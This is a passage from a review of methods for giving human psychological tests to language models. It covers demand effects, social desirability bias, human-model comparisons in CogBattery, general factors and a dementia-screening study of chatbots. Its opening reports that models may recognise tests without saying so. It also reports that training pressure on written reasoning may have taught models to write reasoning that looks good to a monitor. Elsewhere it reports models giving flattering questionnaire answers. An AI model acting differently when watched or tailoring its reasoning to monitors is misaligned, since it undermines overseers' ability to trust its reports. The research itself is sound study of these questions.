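Orne's first remedy, questioning participants afterwards, is easy to try on a model, but the answers are hard to interpret because the question itself may suggest that the conversation was a test. Li and colleagues use the AUROC partly because it doesn't change if the question raises all the scores equally. They acknowledge that the question might raise some scores more than others, for instance by making ambiguous real conversations look suspicious. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers had tested.

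A model questioned after an n-back session also has the whole session in its input, so it can identify the task even if this played no part in its earlier replies. Its answer shows only that the test is recognisable from the transcript. Orne worried that people's explanations, too, might result from their behaviour rather than guide it.

Reasoning written during the test avoids the timing problem, but a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, Anthropic accidentally rewarded and penalized two models for their written reasoning during training. This may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. A remark such as "this looks like a Stroop task" is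 therefore evidence that the model recognized the test, but the lack of such a remark is very weak evidence that it didn't.

### The same experiments with and without their names

A more direct approach is to vary what the model knows about the test and see whether its answers change. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this with five classic effects from psychology:

- **Conformity.** In Solomon Asch's experiment, people choose which of three lines matches another, after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. They go along with the group in about 37 per cent of trials. The score is the rate of conforming.
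- **Anchoring.** People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. The score is 0 if the number has no influence and 1 if the estimate moves all the way to it.
- **Framing.** People prefer a safe option when a choice is about gains and a gamble when the same choice is about losses. The score is the difference in how often they choose the safe option.
- **Sunk cost.** People continue with a failing project because they have already invested in it. The score is the difference that the earlier investment makes.
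- **Minimal groups.** People give more to members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary.

Each experiment had a named version, in which the prompt told the model, for example, that it was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, and an unnamed version, which presented the same task as routine work. Bose ran both versions with the textbook task and with a task that had the same structure but invented material, such as strings of symbols instead of lines or made-up commodities instead of familiar quantities. The invented material was meant to reduce the influence of contamination, though nobody can check whether the training data contained something similar.

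An invented example shows how to read this design. Suppose an effect measures 0.30 with textbook content and 0.28 with invented content when the prompt names the experiment, and 0.05 and 0.04 when it doesn't. The two main comparisons are

naming effect = [(0.30 − 0.05) + (0.28 − 0.04)] / 2 = 0.245

content effect = [(0.30 − 0.28) + (0.05 − 0.04)] / 2 = 0.015

This effect depends almost entirely on the name and hardly at all on whether the content is familiar. A researcher who ran only the two named versions would still see the effect when the content changed, and might conclude that the model has a general bias.

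The table gives Bose's results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. We calculated the last two columns in the same way. For minimal groups, the table shows how often the model refused to take part, which Bose treats as the main finding.

| Measure | Named, textbook | Named, invented | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Naming effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.833 | 0.392 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
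| Anchoring | 0.000 | 1.010 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.03 | −0.98 |
| Framing | 0.619 | 0.787 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| Sunk cost | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Minimal groups (refusals) | 0.238 | 0.100 | 0.144 | 0.194 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The model conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. In some of these replies it gave the right answer and then wrote that it would follow the group, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. Bose also ran the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and neither conformed in more than 1 per cent of trials, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

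The name made little difference to anchoring. The model ignored the anchor when it knew the answer and more or less repeated it when the quantity was invented. Bose points out that repeating the anchor may be sensible, because it was then the only number available. The model may have shown no sunk cost effect because the prompt said that abandoning the project was more cost-effective.

The framing effect depended on the name and was larger with invented content than in the textbook version. This counts against the model reciting the published result, since recitation should have produced a larger effect there. The model may instead have learned in general what a framing experiment is supposed to show. However, each version used only one scenario, so the difference could come from the particular stories.

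Naming the experiment raised refusals by 9.4 percentage points with the textbook groups and lowered them by 9.4 points with the invented ones. The average effect is therefore zero, which hides both changes. Each change is only a little over twice its standard error, even if all 160 trials per condition count as independent, so the pattern needs replication. The refusals also distort the favouritism scores, because each condition lost a different share of its replies. Bose nearly missed the refusals because the scoring program didn't recognise the curly apostrophes in the model's apologies and recorded the replies as unreadable.

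Bose also added a one-sentence personality description to some prompts. When the prompt named the experiment and described a character who "values group harmony highly", Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2 per cent of textbook trials but only 3.8 per cent of trials with invented content. That drop would make sense if the model was recalling the famous experiment. gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7 per cent of textbook trials and 85.8 per cent of trials with invented content. A character "comfortable disagreeing with others" reversed the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B, to −0.319 with textbook content and −0.456 with invented content. These descriptions come close to telling the model what to do, so Bose treats the results as effects of an instruction rather than a personality.

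The same caution applies to the names. A model could take the word "conformity" in "Asch conformity experiment" as a request to conform without knowing anything about Asch. The finding therefore shows that the name changed the answers, but not that the model recognised the experiment and inferred the expected result. Bose suggests giving tasks the wrong name, for example calling the conformity task a study of anchoring. If the model still conformed, the word "conformity" could not be the cause.

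The unnamed results don't show that the model failed to recognise the tasks. The textbook line task is famous, so gpt-oss-120B may have recognised it and answered correctly anyway. Four of the five effects come from this one model. The August and September 2026 versions of the paper report the same 41,904 trials, so they count as a single study.

### Answers that become more desirable

Questionnaires provide clearer evidence that models change their answers without an explicit cue. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave a 100-item personality questionnaire to models from 2022 to 2024. They varied the number of items in each prompt and started a new conversation for every batch. When GPT-4 received 20 items at a time instead of one, its answers scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion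 and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move a person from the average to about the 88th percentile.

This is an example of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. Mummolo and Peterson distinguish it from demand effects, because the admirable answer may not be the one the researcher predicted. It also differs from the Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour caused by knowing that someone is watching.

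Salecha and colleagues found evidence for the first and last steps. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality questionnaire from five random items more than 90 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 saw only one item but was told what the questionnaire was, its answers shifted about as much as when it saw five items at once. Paraphrased items produced a similar shift, so the bias did not depend on the original wording. Reversing the wording of every item roughly halved the shift, to 0.54 standard deviations, which suggests that a habit of agreeing with statements may account for some of it, but apparently not all.

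In an interview in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suggests that models learned this pattern from human text and from training that rewards preferred answers. A group of personality items might then bring it out directly, without anything like a wish to make a good impression or any inference about what the researcher expects.

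Psychologists reduce this bias in people by asking less direct questions. In a factorial survey, participants judge descriptions of people that vary in several ways at once, such as occupation, nationality and gender, so they can't easily tell which detail the researcher cares about. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) used four such surveys with 11 models and about 500 people per survey. The method did not have the same benefit for models. Models trained to follow instructions often rated marginalised groups more favourably, while less explicit tests still found bias against those groups. Some models, for example, rated people from Syria higher than people from Poland or Ukraine, whereas human participants rated people from mainly Muslim countries lower.

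Weeber and colleagues suggest that mentioning a marginalised group triggers behaviour learned in training. If so, the model can behave this way without recognising that it is being tested. It would respond the same way to an ordinary user who mentioned the group, and disguising the purpose of the study would not prevent this.

### When hiding the design causes the problem

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) describes a problem that arises when researchers hide the experiment from a model, which Bose's results might suggest they should always do. Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and decide whether to buy each of 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. Each prompt gave one price and didn't mention an experiment. About 1,000 people answered similar questions, and fewer of them chose to buy as the price rose.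 The model's purchases first increased and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

They found a likely reason by asking the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for what the shopper had paid last time and what competing products cost. These prices tend to move together in real shops, but an experiment should change one thing and hold everything else constant, and here changing the price changed the other details too. Random assignment prevents this problem with people because their shopping history is fixed before the researcher shows them a price, whereas the model infers a simulated shopper's history from the prompt, which includes the price.

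Gui and Toubia describe the prompt as ambiguous between two questions:

P(purchase | do(price = x)) and P(purchase | price = x)

A researcher might ask what happens if someone sets the price to x, or what shoppers do when they happen to find that price. The answers differ whenever prices are related to other things that influence shoppers. A model trained on descriptions of ordinary life may well answer the second question when the researcher means the first.

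Adding the missing details to the prompt only partly helped. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a competing drink, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice the competitor's price, but mentioning it in the prompt made it determine what the simulated shoppers bought.

They recommend explaining the design instead. In their alternative prompt, they said that the price was random, gave its range and added that the customer didn't know this. Predictions improved for every model they tested, by between 1 and more than 60 per cent. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.532 to 0.397. However, they also changed the model's role from the customer to an expert predicting a customer's behaviour, which may explain some of the improvement.

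Researchers facing these two problems can explain a study's design to a model without identifying the experiment. Gui and Toubia's prompt explained how the prices were set without saying what result to expect, while Bose's named prompts identified a famous experiment. The purpose of the study also matters. Gui and Toubia wanted to predict what people would do, so an accurate prediction was a success however the model arrived at it. But a good prediction of human scores doesn't help a researcher who wants to measure the model's own working memory.

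### When the expected result is an error

Social desirability is unlikely to inflate scores on performance tests as much as scores on personality questionnaires. A model can appear more agreeable on a questionnaire by choosing different answers, but to score well on backward digit span it has to produce the correct sequence. Recognising the test might still prompt the model to reason more carefully.

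But demand characteristics could make a performance score worse. A model that has read about human errors on n-back or Stroop tasks might reproduce them when the prompt casts it as a participant in a named experiment, even though it could answer correctly. The closest case in Bose's study is conformity, because the line-matching task has a right answer. With textbook content and no personality, gpt-oss-120B resisted the group's wrong answer in every unnamed trial but gave it in 83 per cent of the named ones. The word "Stroop" may not have a similar effect, since it doesn't describe a behaviour as "conformity" does, and Bose didn't test any executive functions.

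If such imitation occurs, it would affect the condition effect more than overall accuracy. Suppose a model gets 98 per cent of matching and 96 per cent of conflicting Stroop items right when the prompt doesn't name the task, and 98 and 85 per cent when it does. Naming the task would increase the condition effect from 2 to 13 points, making the result look much more like human interference. A researcher who ran only the named version could mistake the model's knowledge of the Stroop effect for weak inhibition.

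Few studies compare prompts that include the test's name with prompts that leave it out. The card-sorting prompt in the NeuroCognition tests included the name, and there was no version without it. Most of the models scored near the maximum on the easy text version, so the name evidently didn't make them imitate human errors on a large scale. It may still have slightly raised or lowered their scores.

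Gui and Toubia's problem is probably smaller in these tasks, because whether a letter matches the one two places back doesn't depend on anything the prompt leaves out. The problem could return if the researcher asks the model to play a person. A prompt that gives a simulated patient ten seconds per card may suggest a different kind of patient than a prompt that allows a minute, and the model's answers could change for that reason alone.

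Orne's second remedy is easier to use with models than with people, because a new conversation contains nothing from the earlier session. A researcher can show the model the full procedure in a separate conversation and ask what result the experimenter expects. The researcher can then compare that prediction with the model's scores when the prompt doesn't name the task, names it correctly or gives it a wrong name. If errors on conflicting items increase only with the correct name, and by about as much as the model predicted, imitation is a likely explanation. If the errors are the same under all three prompts, the name isn't causing them, although the model may still have recognised the task from its format.

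## Comparing models with people: errors, norms and ability groupings

Most studies that give a model a human test compare its score with people's. In the loosest comparison, researchers check only whether models show the same effect as people, such as more errors on conflicting Stroop items than on matching ones. *CogBattery* (July 2026) goes further by comparing the errors in each condition with human data. It tested 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on text versions of 13 standard experimental tasks.

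### How CogBattery makes the comparison

The models belong to 23 families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and have from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. Three write out their reasoning before answering, and the other 51 answer directly. The paradigms cover working memory, cognitive control, memory for word lists and stories, reasoning about other minds, and metacognition (the ability to judge one's own answers).

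No group of people has taken all 13 tasks, so the human data for each task come from a separate published study, usually one that includes individual records. For several tasks, the models received the same sequences of items as particular participants. But nobody gave the text versions to people, so any gap between models and people may come partly from the adaptation. The researchers also did not test for contamination, although some of the items had been published.

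Models from the same family aren't independent cases. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 40 models, used a statistical model that allowed for shared origins. *CogBattery* instead resampled whole families. It drew families at random, with repeats allowed, kept all the members of each one, and recalculated the average gap between models and people. After 5,000 rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the results gave an interval for the gap. The interval would be wide if a single large family were responsible for the gap.

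Some models may be unable to do a task at all, so the researchers also set a minimum score, or gate, for each task. The n-back gate, for example, requires reliably more hits than false alarms. These gates are low. Of the 32 models that passed the n-back gate, 19 averaged less than 60 per cent across matches and non-matches, where guessing gives 50. A model can pass the Stroop gate by reading the word and ignoring the colour, because the gate uses items in which the two match.

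### The same effect with different errors

In 2-back, both people and models report more false matches for lures (familiar letters in the wrong position) than for other non-matching letters. This similarity is not enough to show that familiarity misleads them in the same way, because the models also reported a match for 32.8 per cent of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7.1 per cent for people. The models accepted true matches only 4.8 percentage points more often than lures, compared with 36.7 points for people.

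Sixteen models gave nearly the same answer to every item, but they don't explain the excess of false matches, which was still 23.8 points without them. The misunderstanding that Hu and Lewis found probably isn't the cause either. A model that did 1-back would accept letters that repeat the previous one, which presumably count as lures here, but reject ordinary letters.

In the text version of the Stroop task, the model receives a word with a colour label and has to name the colour. Conflict between the two raised the error rate by 37.1 percentage points in models and 5.1 in people. On conflicting items, models answered with the word 37.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for people, and these answers account for most of the models' errors. The sizes of the two effects are hard to compare, though, because conflict mainly slows people down. A model that misunderstood which of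 the two colours to report would also make the same errors.

The word-list task shows how adapting a test for models can make them look both better and worse than people. People hear 16 words five times and recall as many as they can after each round. They began with 7.2 words on average and gained about 1.5 per round, while models began with 13.5 and lost about 0.3 per round. The list stayed in the models' prompt, so these scores don't show that models remember better or learn less well than people. It is harder to explain why models added an average of 19.2 words that weren't on the list when they recalled it with cues, compared with 1.1 for people.

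### What minimum scores and model size change

The table shows the human result for eight measures and how far the models' average was above or below it. "Large models" are the nine with 27 billion parameters or more, none of which wrote out reasoning before answering. Figures are percentages or percentage points, except for the word list and confidence.

| Measure | People | Gap, all 54 models | Gap, models that passed the gate | Gap, large models |
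|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-back: false matches on ordinary letters | 7.1 | +25.7 | +26.6 | +35.1 |
| Stroop: errors added by conflict | 5.1 | +32.0 | +34.8 | +4.3 |
| Flanker: errors added by conflict | 5.9 | +6.5 | +31.9 | +10.0 |
| Go/no-go: responses to the "stop" colour | 21.4 | +4.0 | −4.9 | −21.4 |
| Digit span: forward minus backward accuracy | 4.7 | +37.2 | +37.8 | +15.1 |
| Word list: words gained per round | 1.55 | −1.84 | −1.95 | −1.55 |
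| False-belief stories: accuracy | 98.3 | −21.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Confidence: separating right from wrong answers | 0.714 | −0.141 | −0.108 | −0.026 |

The flanker gap grew from 6.5 to 31.9 points when the researchers excluded models that couldn't reliably answer the matching items. A model that guesses on every item makes about as many errors with conflict as without it, so including such models had made the average look more human. In a false-memory task, the gate shrank the gap instead. People wrongly recognise words related to a list they have studied far more often than unrelated words. This difference was 29.3 points smaller across all the models than in people, but only 5.8 points smaller, and no longer reliably so, among the 21 models that passed the gate.

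The large models came much closer to people on Stroop conflict and on confidence. These estimates are rough because they come from only nine models in six families, and the interval for the Stroop gap runs from −3.1 to 14.2 points. The large models' excess of false matches on n-back did not shrink, and it appeared in seven of the nine models.

Large models can also move away from people by doing better. None of the nine responded to the "stop" colour in the go/no-go task, where people made this error on about a fifth of the trials. To compare tasks, the researchers divided each model's gap by the standard deviation among people:

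distance = |model's score − human average| / human standard deviation

On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70 per cent of the models were over one standard deviation from the human average, and larger models were not consistently closer to it. A drawback of measuring in standard deviations is that the same gap in scores counts as smaller on a task where people's scores vary more.

*CogBattery* included no closed models, such as GPT-5. The best evidence on those comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, which compared ten models with people by which versions of its tests were hardest for them. The rank correlation between two people was typically 0.79. The correlation with people was 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, but near zero or negative for the other eight models. The paper infers that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro share some structure with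 human cognition. That is a lot to conclude from what appear to be about ten test conditions, especially since a version with more boxes or more rules would be harder for almost any system.

### Confidence and bets

In one of the metacognition tasks, participants answer two-choice questions and rate their confidence. On average, the *CogBattery* models were less accurate than people (65.9 against 72.2 per cent) but more confident (85.9 against 79.3 per cent), though only 21 of the 54 models showed both differences. The AUROC, which here is the probability that a correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, was 0.573 for models and 0.714 for people.

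The models' token probabilities were a better guide to whether an answer was right than their confidence ratings were. The researchers reran the 51 models that answer directly and recorded the probability of each option. In the 41 models that gave enough usable data, these probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.763, slightly better than people's ratings. The same models' stated confidence reached only 0.569. A low score for stated confidence therefore doesn't show that a model lacks information about its own accuracy. Turning that information into a rating may be an auxiliary demand that many models handle badly.

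In the other metacognition task, participants judge whether strings of letters follow a hidden set of rules and wager one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same wager, including Gemma 3 27B, which classified 86.7 per cent of the strings correctly but always bet low. In the rerun, the researchers replaced the amounts with the letters A and B and tried both ways of assigning letters to amounts. Thirty of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90 per cent of the time, whichever amount it stood for. These included 21 of the 36 rerun models that had always made the same wager before. Most of the constant betting was therefore probably a preference for a label rather than a lack of insight, and a study with only one assignment of labels could easily have reported it as extreme caution.

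### Do human groupings of tasks predict models' scores?

If working memory is a single ability in language models, a model's digit-span score should help to predict its n-back score. The *CogBattery* researchers tested this for all five groups of tasks, using one performance score per task. They left out one family of models at a time and used the rest to work out how to predict each task's score. The first prediction used only the main dimension shared by the other 12 tasks. The second added the model's average on the other tasks in the same group. They then applied both to the family they had left out and compared the size of the errors:

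gain = 1 − (error with the group added / error without it)

Adding the group reduced the error by 3.0 per cent, with an interval from −5.9 to 6.0 per cent. The researchers also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes, and 14.62 per cent of these did at least as well as the human grouping. The human grouping was therefore not significantly better than chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

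This result doesn't prove the grouping wrong. The researchers checked the test on simulated scores in which tasks grouped about as strongly as in one human sample. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5 per cent of random groupings did as well as the true one, so the test would probably have detected a grouping of that strength, but it could miss a weaker one. The other criterion, an interval for the gain that excludes zero, was met in only 26 of 100 simulations.

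The human standard is also uncertain. Grouping strength can be expressed as

δ = average correlation within groups − average correlation between groups

For five tasks that 345 people had completed, δ was 0.158 in people and −0.022 in models. The interval for the difference, −0.102 to 0.371, includes zero, so the data don't establish that tasks group less strongly in models than in people. In a second sample of 409 people, one way of scoring the false-memory task made δ negative for people too.

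The adaptation keeps the items visible, which may have removed the memory demand that links some of the tasks in people. N-back and digit span correlated at 0.317 in the first human sample but only 0.076 in models. The models' scores on these tasks were highly reliable, so poor reliability doesn't explain the weak correlation. The study hasn't found a working memory ability in the models, so until there is better evidence, the label "working memory" in *CogBattery* describes only where the tasks came from.

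### A general factor across benchmarks

Models' scores on different tasks partly reflect a common dimension. In *CogBattery*, the main dimension accounted for 39 per cent of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Studies of ordinary benchmarks find a stronger one. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models and 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's cognitive tests. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

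Ilić and Gignac had also expected the tests to fall into four narrower groups taken from human intelligence research (reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge). The statistical model with these groups failed because it could fit the data only with negative variances, which are impossible. One test they had classed as reasoning, in which the language model must give the most likely continuation of a scene, correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but only 0.45 with a mathematical test from its own group. Their final statistical model had the general factor and a combined factor for knowledge and reading.

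An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found a less uniform pattern. Its tasks correlated at 0.56 on average and divided into several factors, including one for language modelling and one for reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The number of factors evidently depends on which models and tests a study includes.

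A general factor can appear even if no general ability causes it. Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.8 with model size and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Researchers can remove the influence of size with a partial correlation:

r₁₂.ₛ = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛ r₂ₛ) / √[(1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²)]

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with size. In the example, the result is zero. When *CogBattery* removed the effect of size from every task, the main dimension's share of the variance fell from 39 to 27 per cent, so size explains only part of what the tasks share.

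Time has a similar effect. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that models aren't independent draws from a population, as people roughly are. Developers design each model to improve on the last, so scores on different tests tend to rise together from early models to later ones. Models also share much of their training text, and companies optimise them for known benchmarks. Krakauer therefore distinguishes between the general factor as a statistical summary and the claim that a single capacity produces it, as psychologists also do for people.

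Krakauer also suggests that the factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared. On four benchmarks, the main dimension explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline. If four models had random scores on four tests, the main dimension would explain roughly 60 per cent of the variance on average.

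*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports a strong correlation between general benchmarks and its three neuropsychological tests. A general factor would also produce this correlation, so it can't show that the tests measure flexibility or working memory.

### A dementia test for chatbots

Clinicians compare a patient's score with norms, the scores of a reference group, and often with a cut-off below which they suspect a disorder. Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz applied such a cut-off to five chatbots in *Age against the machine* (December 2024). They used the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point screening test for early dementia that includes drawing a clock, recalling five words and stating the date and place. They adapted some items, for example by presenting letters of the alphabet in writing and accepting the word "tap" instead of a tap of the hand.

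Only ChatGPT 4o reached the usual cut-off of 26. Dayan and colleagues wrote that the lower scores indicated mild cognitive impairment and possibly early dementia. They also compared the weaker results of older versions with decline in older patients.

The paper appeared in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, which traditionally includes humorous research. Dayan and colleagues said they meant the clinical terms only as metaphor, but they were serious in concluding that weakness in visual and executive tasks could limit chatbots' use in medicine. BMJ Group (2024) repeated their remark about "virtual patients" in its press release. Language Log's *Age against the machine* notes that several news outlets took the paper literally. Scientific writers have also cited the result without mentioning the humor. *DiAbot*, a paper about a chatbot for dementia screening, cites the below-cut-off scores as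 a finding about leading models.

Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows* describes two letters criticising the study. Aya Awwad, a research fellow at a Boston hospital, argued that drawing and knowing one's location have little to do with the text-based work that chatbots might do in a clinic. Aaron Sterling and Roxana Daneshjou objected that the study tested each model only once, and that showing decline would require repeated tests. This second objection defeats the claim about ageing, because Gemini 1.0's lower score than Gemini 1.5 does not show that Gemini 1.0 got worse over time. Dayan replied that critics had taken the framing too literally, and that testing chatbots in the same way as people was meant to reveal how the two differ.

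### What a cut-off means

Healthy people often score below 26 too. *The Montreal Cognitive Assessment at the Framingham Heart Study* (Muller, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 24.69 for 2,637 American adults without signs of impairment, slightly below the two chatbots that scored 25. The adults' average age was 54. The table compares them with the five chatbots on the parts of the test where the results differ most.

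| Part of the test (maximum) | Healthy adults | ChatGPT 4o | ChatGPT 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (30) | 24.69 | 26 | 25 | 25 | 22 | 16 |
| Drawing and connecting circles (5) | 4.12 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Recalling five words later (5) | 2.35 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Date and place (6) | 5.92 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

ChatGPT 4 and Claude each lost two points for not stating where they were. With those points, both would have scored 27, and Dayan and colleagues would not have classed them as impaired. A patient who doesn't know which city they are in may be seriously ill, while Claude replied that the answer depended on the user's location.

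A cut-off comes from comparing groups of people whose condition doctors have already established by other means. *Normative Data for the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) in Mexican Adults* describes how the test's developers chose 26. They tested 277 older adults who had mild Alzheimer's disease, had mild cognitive impairment or were healthy, and looked for the score that best separated them. Researchers often judge a possible cut-off by Youden's index:

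J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of impaired people who score below the cut-off, and specificity is the share of healthy people who score at or above it. Thomann, Berres and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced diagnostic accuracy for neurocognitive disorders*, used this index to revise the cut-off for the German version because the original misclassified too many healthy people as impaired. Another common method, described in *Potential challenges to harmonize post-stroke cognitive assessment and its prognostic value*, sets the cut-off at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average of healthy people of the same age and education. For the Framingham adults as a whole, 1.5 standard deviations below the average is a score of about 20, and only Gemini 1.0 scored lower.

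The right cut-off differs even between human populations. Muller and colleagues list proposals from 18.5 to 27. In their own sample, university graduates under 40 averaged 26.3, and people aged 70 or over with no education beyond high school averaged 20.8. Illingworth, Pahar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools*, tested 200 healthy adults from ethnic minority communities in the UK, most of whom had a first language other than English. The cut-off of 26 misclassified 47.5 per cent of them as impaired. Two tests designed for people from different cultures misclassified fewer than 4 per cent.

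A low score also means different things depending on how common the disorder is. If p is the share of people tested who have it, then

P(impaired | low score) = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Illingworth and colleagues cite a review in which sensitivity was 93.7 per cent and specificity was 58.8 per cent for clinic patients. With these values, a person with a low score has a 69 per cent chance of being impaired in a clinic where half the patients are impaired, but a 20 per cent chance in a group where a tenth are.

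None of these quantities exists for language models. No independent diagnosis divides them into impaired and healthy, so a researcher can't calculate the sensitivity or specificity of any score. Models also have no age or years of schooling that would place them in a reference group. If "impairment" means a disease of the brain, p is zero for a model, so the probability of impairment is also zero, however low the score.

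Researchers could set a meaningful threshold for models by linking test scores to an outcome they can check independently, such as errors in summarising medical records. They would need to measure both the scores and the outcome in many models, then recheck the threshold on new ones, since the link might not hold for models trained differently. Clock-drawing scores might not predict those errors at all, as Awwad's criticism suggests.

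## From behaviour to mechanism: dissociations and the Stroop dispute

Dayan and colleagues used a clinical test to rate chatbots, as a doctor might use it to screen patients. Neuropsychologists also study patients to learn how the healthy mind is organised. If an injury destroys one ability and leaves another intact, the two presumably depend on at least partly different mechanisms, meaning the internal parts and operations that produce behaviour. In a widely reported study from June 2026, researchers applied similar reasoning to language models. The models could read coloured words almost perfectly but often failed to name the ink colour, and the researchers concluded that the models' architecture lacks a mechanism that people have.

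### What an injury can reveal

In 1986 the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out the assumptions behind inferences from patients to the normal mind. Call the theory of the normal system M and the proposed injury L. The theory gains support if M, once changed by L, would produce the patient's performance P:

L(M) = P

The psychologist observes only P, so without limits on M and L almost any theory could fit. Caramazza limited M by assuming universality, meaning that healthy people share the same cognitive architecture. Without this assumption, a patient's errors would show only how that patient's mind had been organised. He limited L by assuming transparency, meaning that an injury may remove or disrupt parts of the system but doesn't add new ones, so what remains is recognisably the normal system.

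Neither assumption is exactly true. Some people who can no longer recognise written words at a glance learn to read by naming each letter in turn. Their reading times rise steeply with word length, so they are weak evidence of how these people read before the injury. Psychologists can usually allow for such cases, because the patient is using ordinary abilities in an unusual way.

### Two patients with opposite losses

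In a dissociation, one ability is impaired while another is spared. A famous case is the patient known as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner parts of both his temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could hardly form lasting memories of new events, but he could still repeat a list of digits about as well as other people.

That result could also come from a single kind of memory, if learning something for good is harder than repeating digits and a partly damaged memory fails at the harder task first. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice then described a patient, K.F., with the opposite pattern. He could reliably repeat only one or two digits, yet he learned and retained lists of words normally, so the two patients together form a double dissociation.

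A short argument shows why the second patient matters so much. Suppose both tasks depended on a single resource, r, and performance on each rose with it:

digit span = f(r), lasting memory = g(r)

If the resource alone determined performance, H.M.'s better digit span would mean he had more of it than K.F., but K.F.'s better lasting memory would mean H.M. had less. At least one other factor must therefore be involved. This argument relies on universality because it works only if f and g are the same for both men.

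Many psychologists went further and inferred that each ability had its own dedicated component, or module. David Plaut showed in 1995 that this doesn't follow. He damaged an artificial neural network that he and Shallice had built to pronounce written words by way of their meaning. One set of connections produced a rough version of the meaning, and another "cleaned up" the result by pulling it towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Damage to the first set impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the clean-up connections impaired the reading of concrete words more, because these had more features of meaning in the network and relied more on the clean-up.

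The network thus produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, even though it had no module for either and both sets of connections helped process every word. Plaut also made many random lesions of the same size in the same place, and their effects varied so much that he warned against building theories on striking single cases. A double dissociation still rules out a single shared resource, but it doesn't show how the system is divided.

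### When nobody has damaged the test-taker

Language models are also neural networks, so Plaut's warning applies to them. The argument from H.M. and K.F. has a further problem when it compares two models instead of two patients. One model may be better at digit span and the other at card sorting because their developers trained them on different text or connected them to different image software. f and g may therefore differ between the models, which could then show opposite strengths even if each used a single resource for every task.

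Transparency fails for a simpler reason: an ordinary model has no injury. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes how people with prefrontal damage tend to fall back on frequent actions and neglect instructions. A model that reads the word when told to name the ink colour looks much like such a patient. But psychologists know what the patient has lost because they know how people without the damage behave. There is no healthy version of GPT-4o to compare it with, and its failure may reflect something it never learned.

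Researchers can create the missing comparison with an ablation, in which they switch off a chosen part of a model and run the same test again. They don't need universality to interpret the result, because they test the same network before and after and know exactly what they removed. But the damage isn't perfectly transparent. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they removed one layer of a language model, later layers partly compensated. An ablation can show that a part contributes to a behaviour, which makes it better evidence than most brain injuries, but it doesn't settle whether the part deserves a name taken from human psychology.

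### Coloured words in long lists

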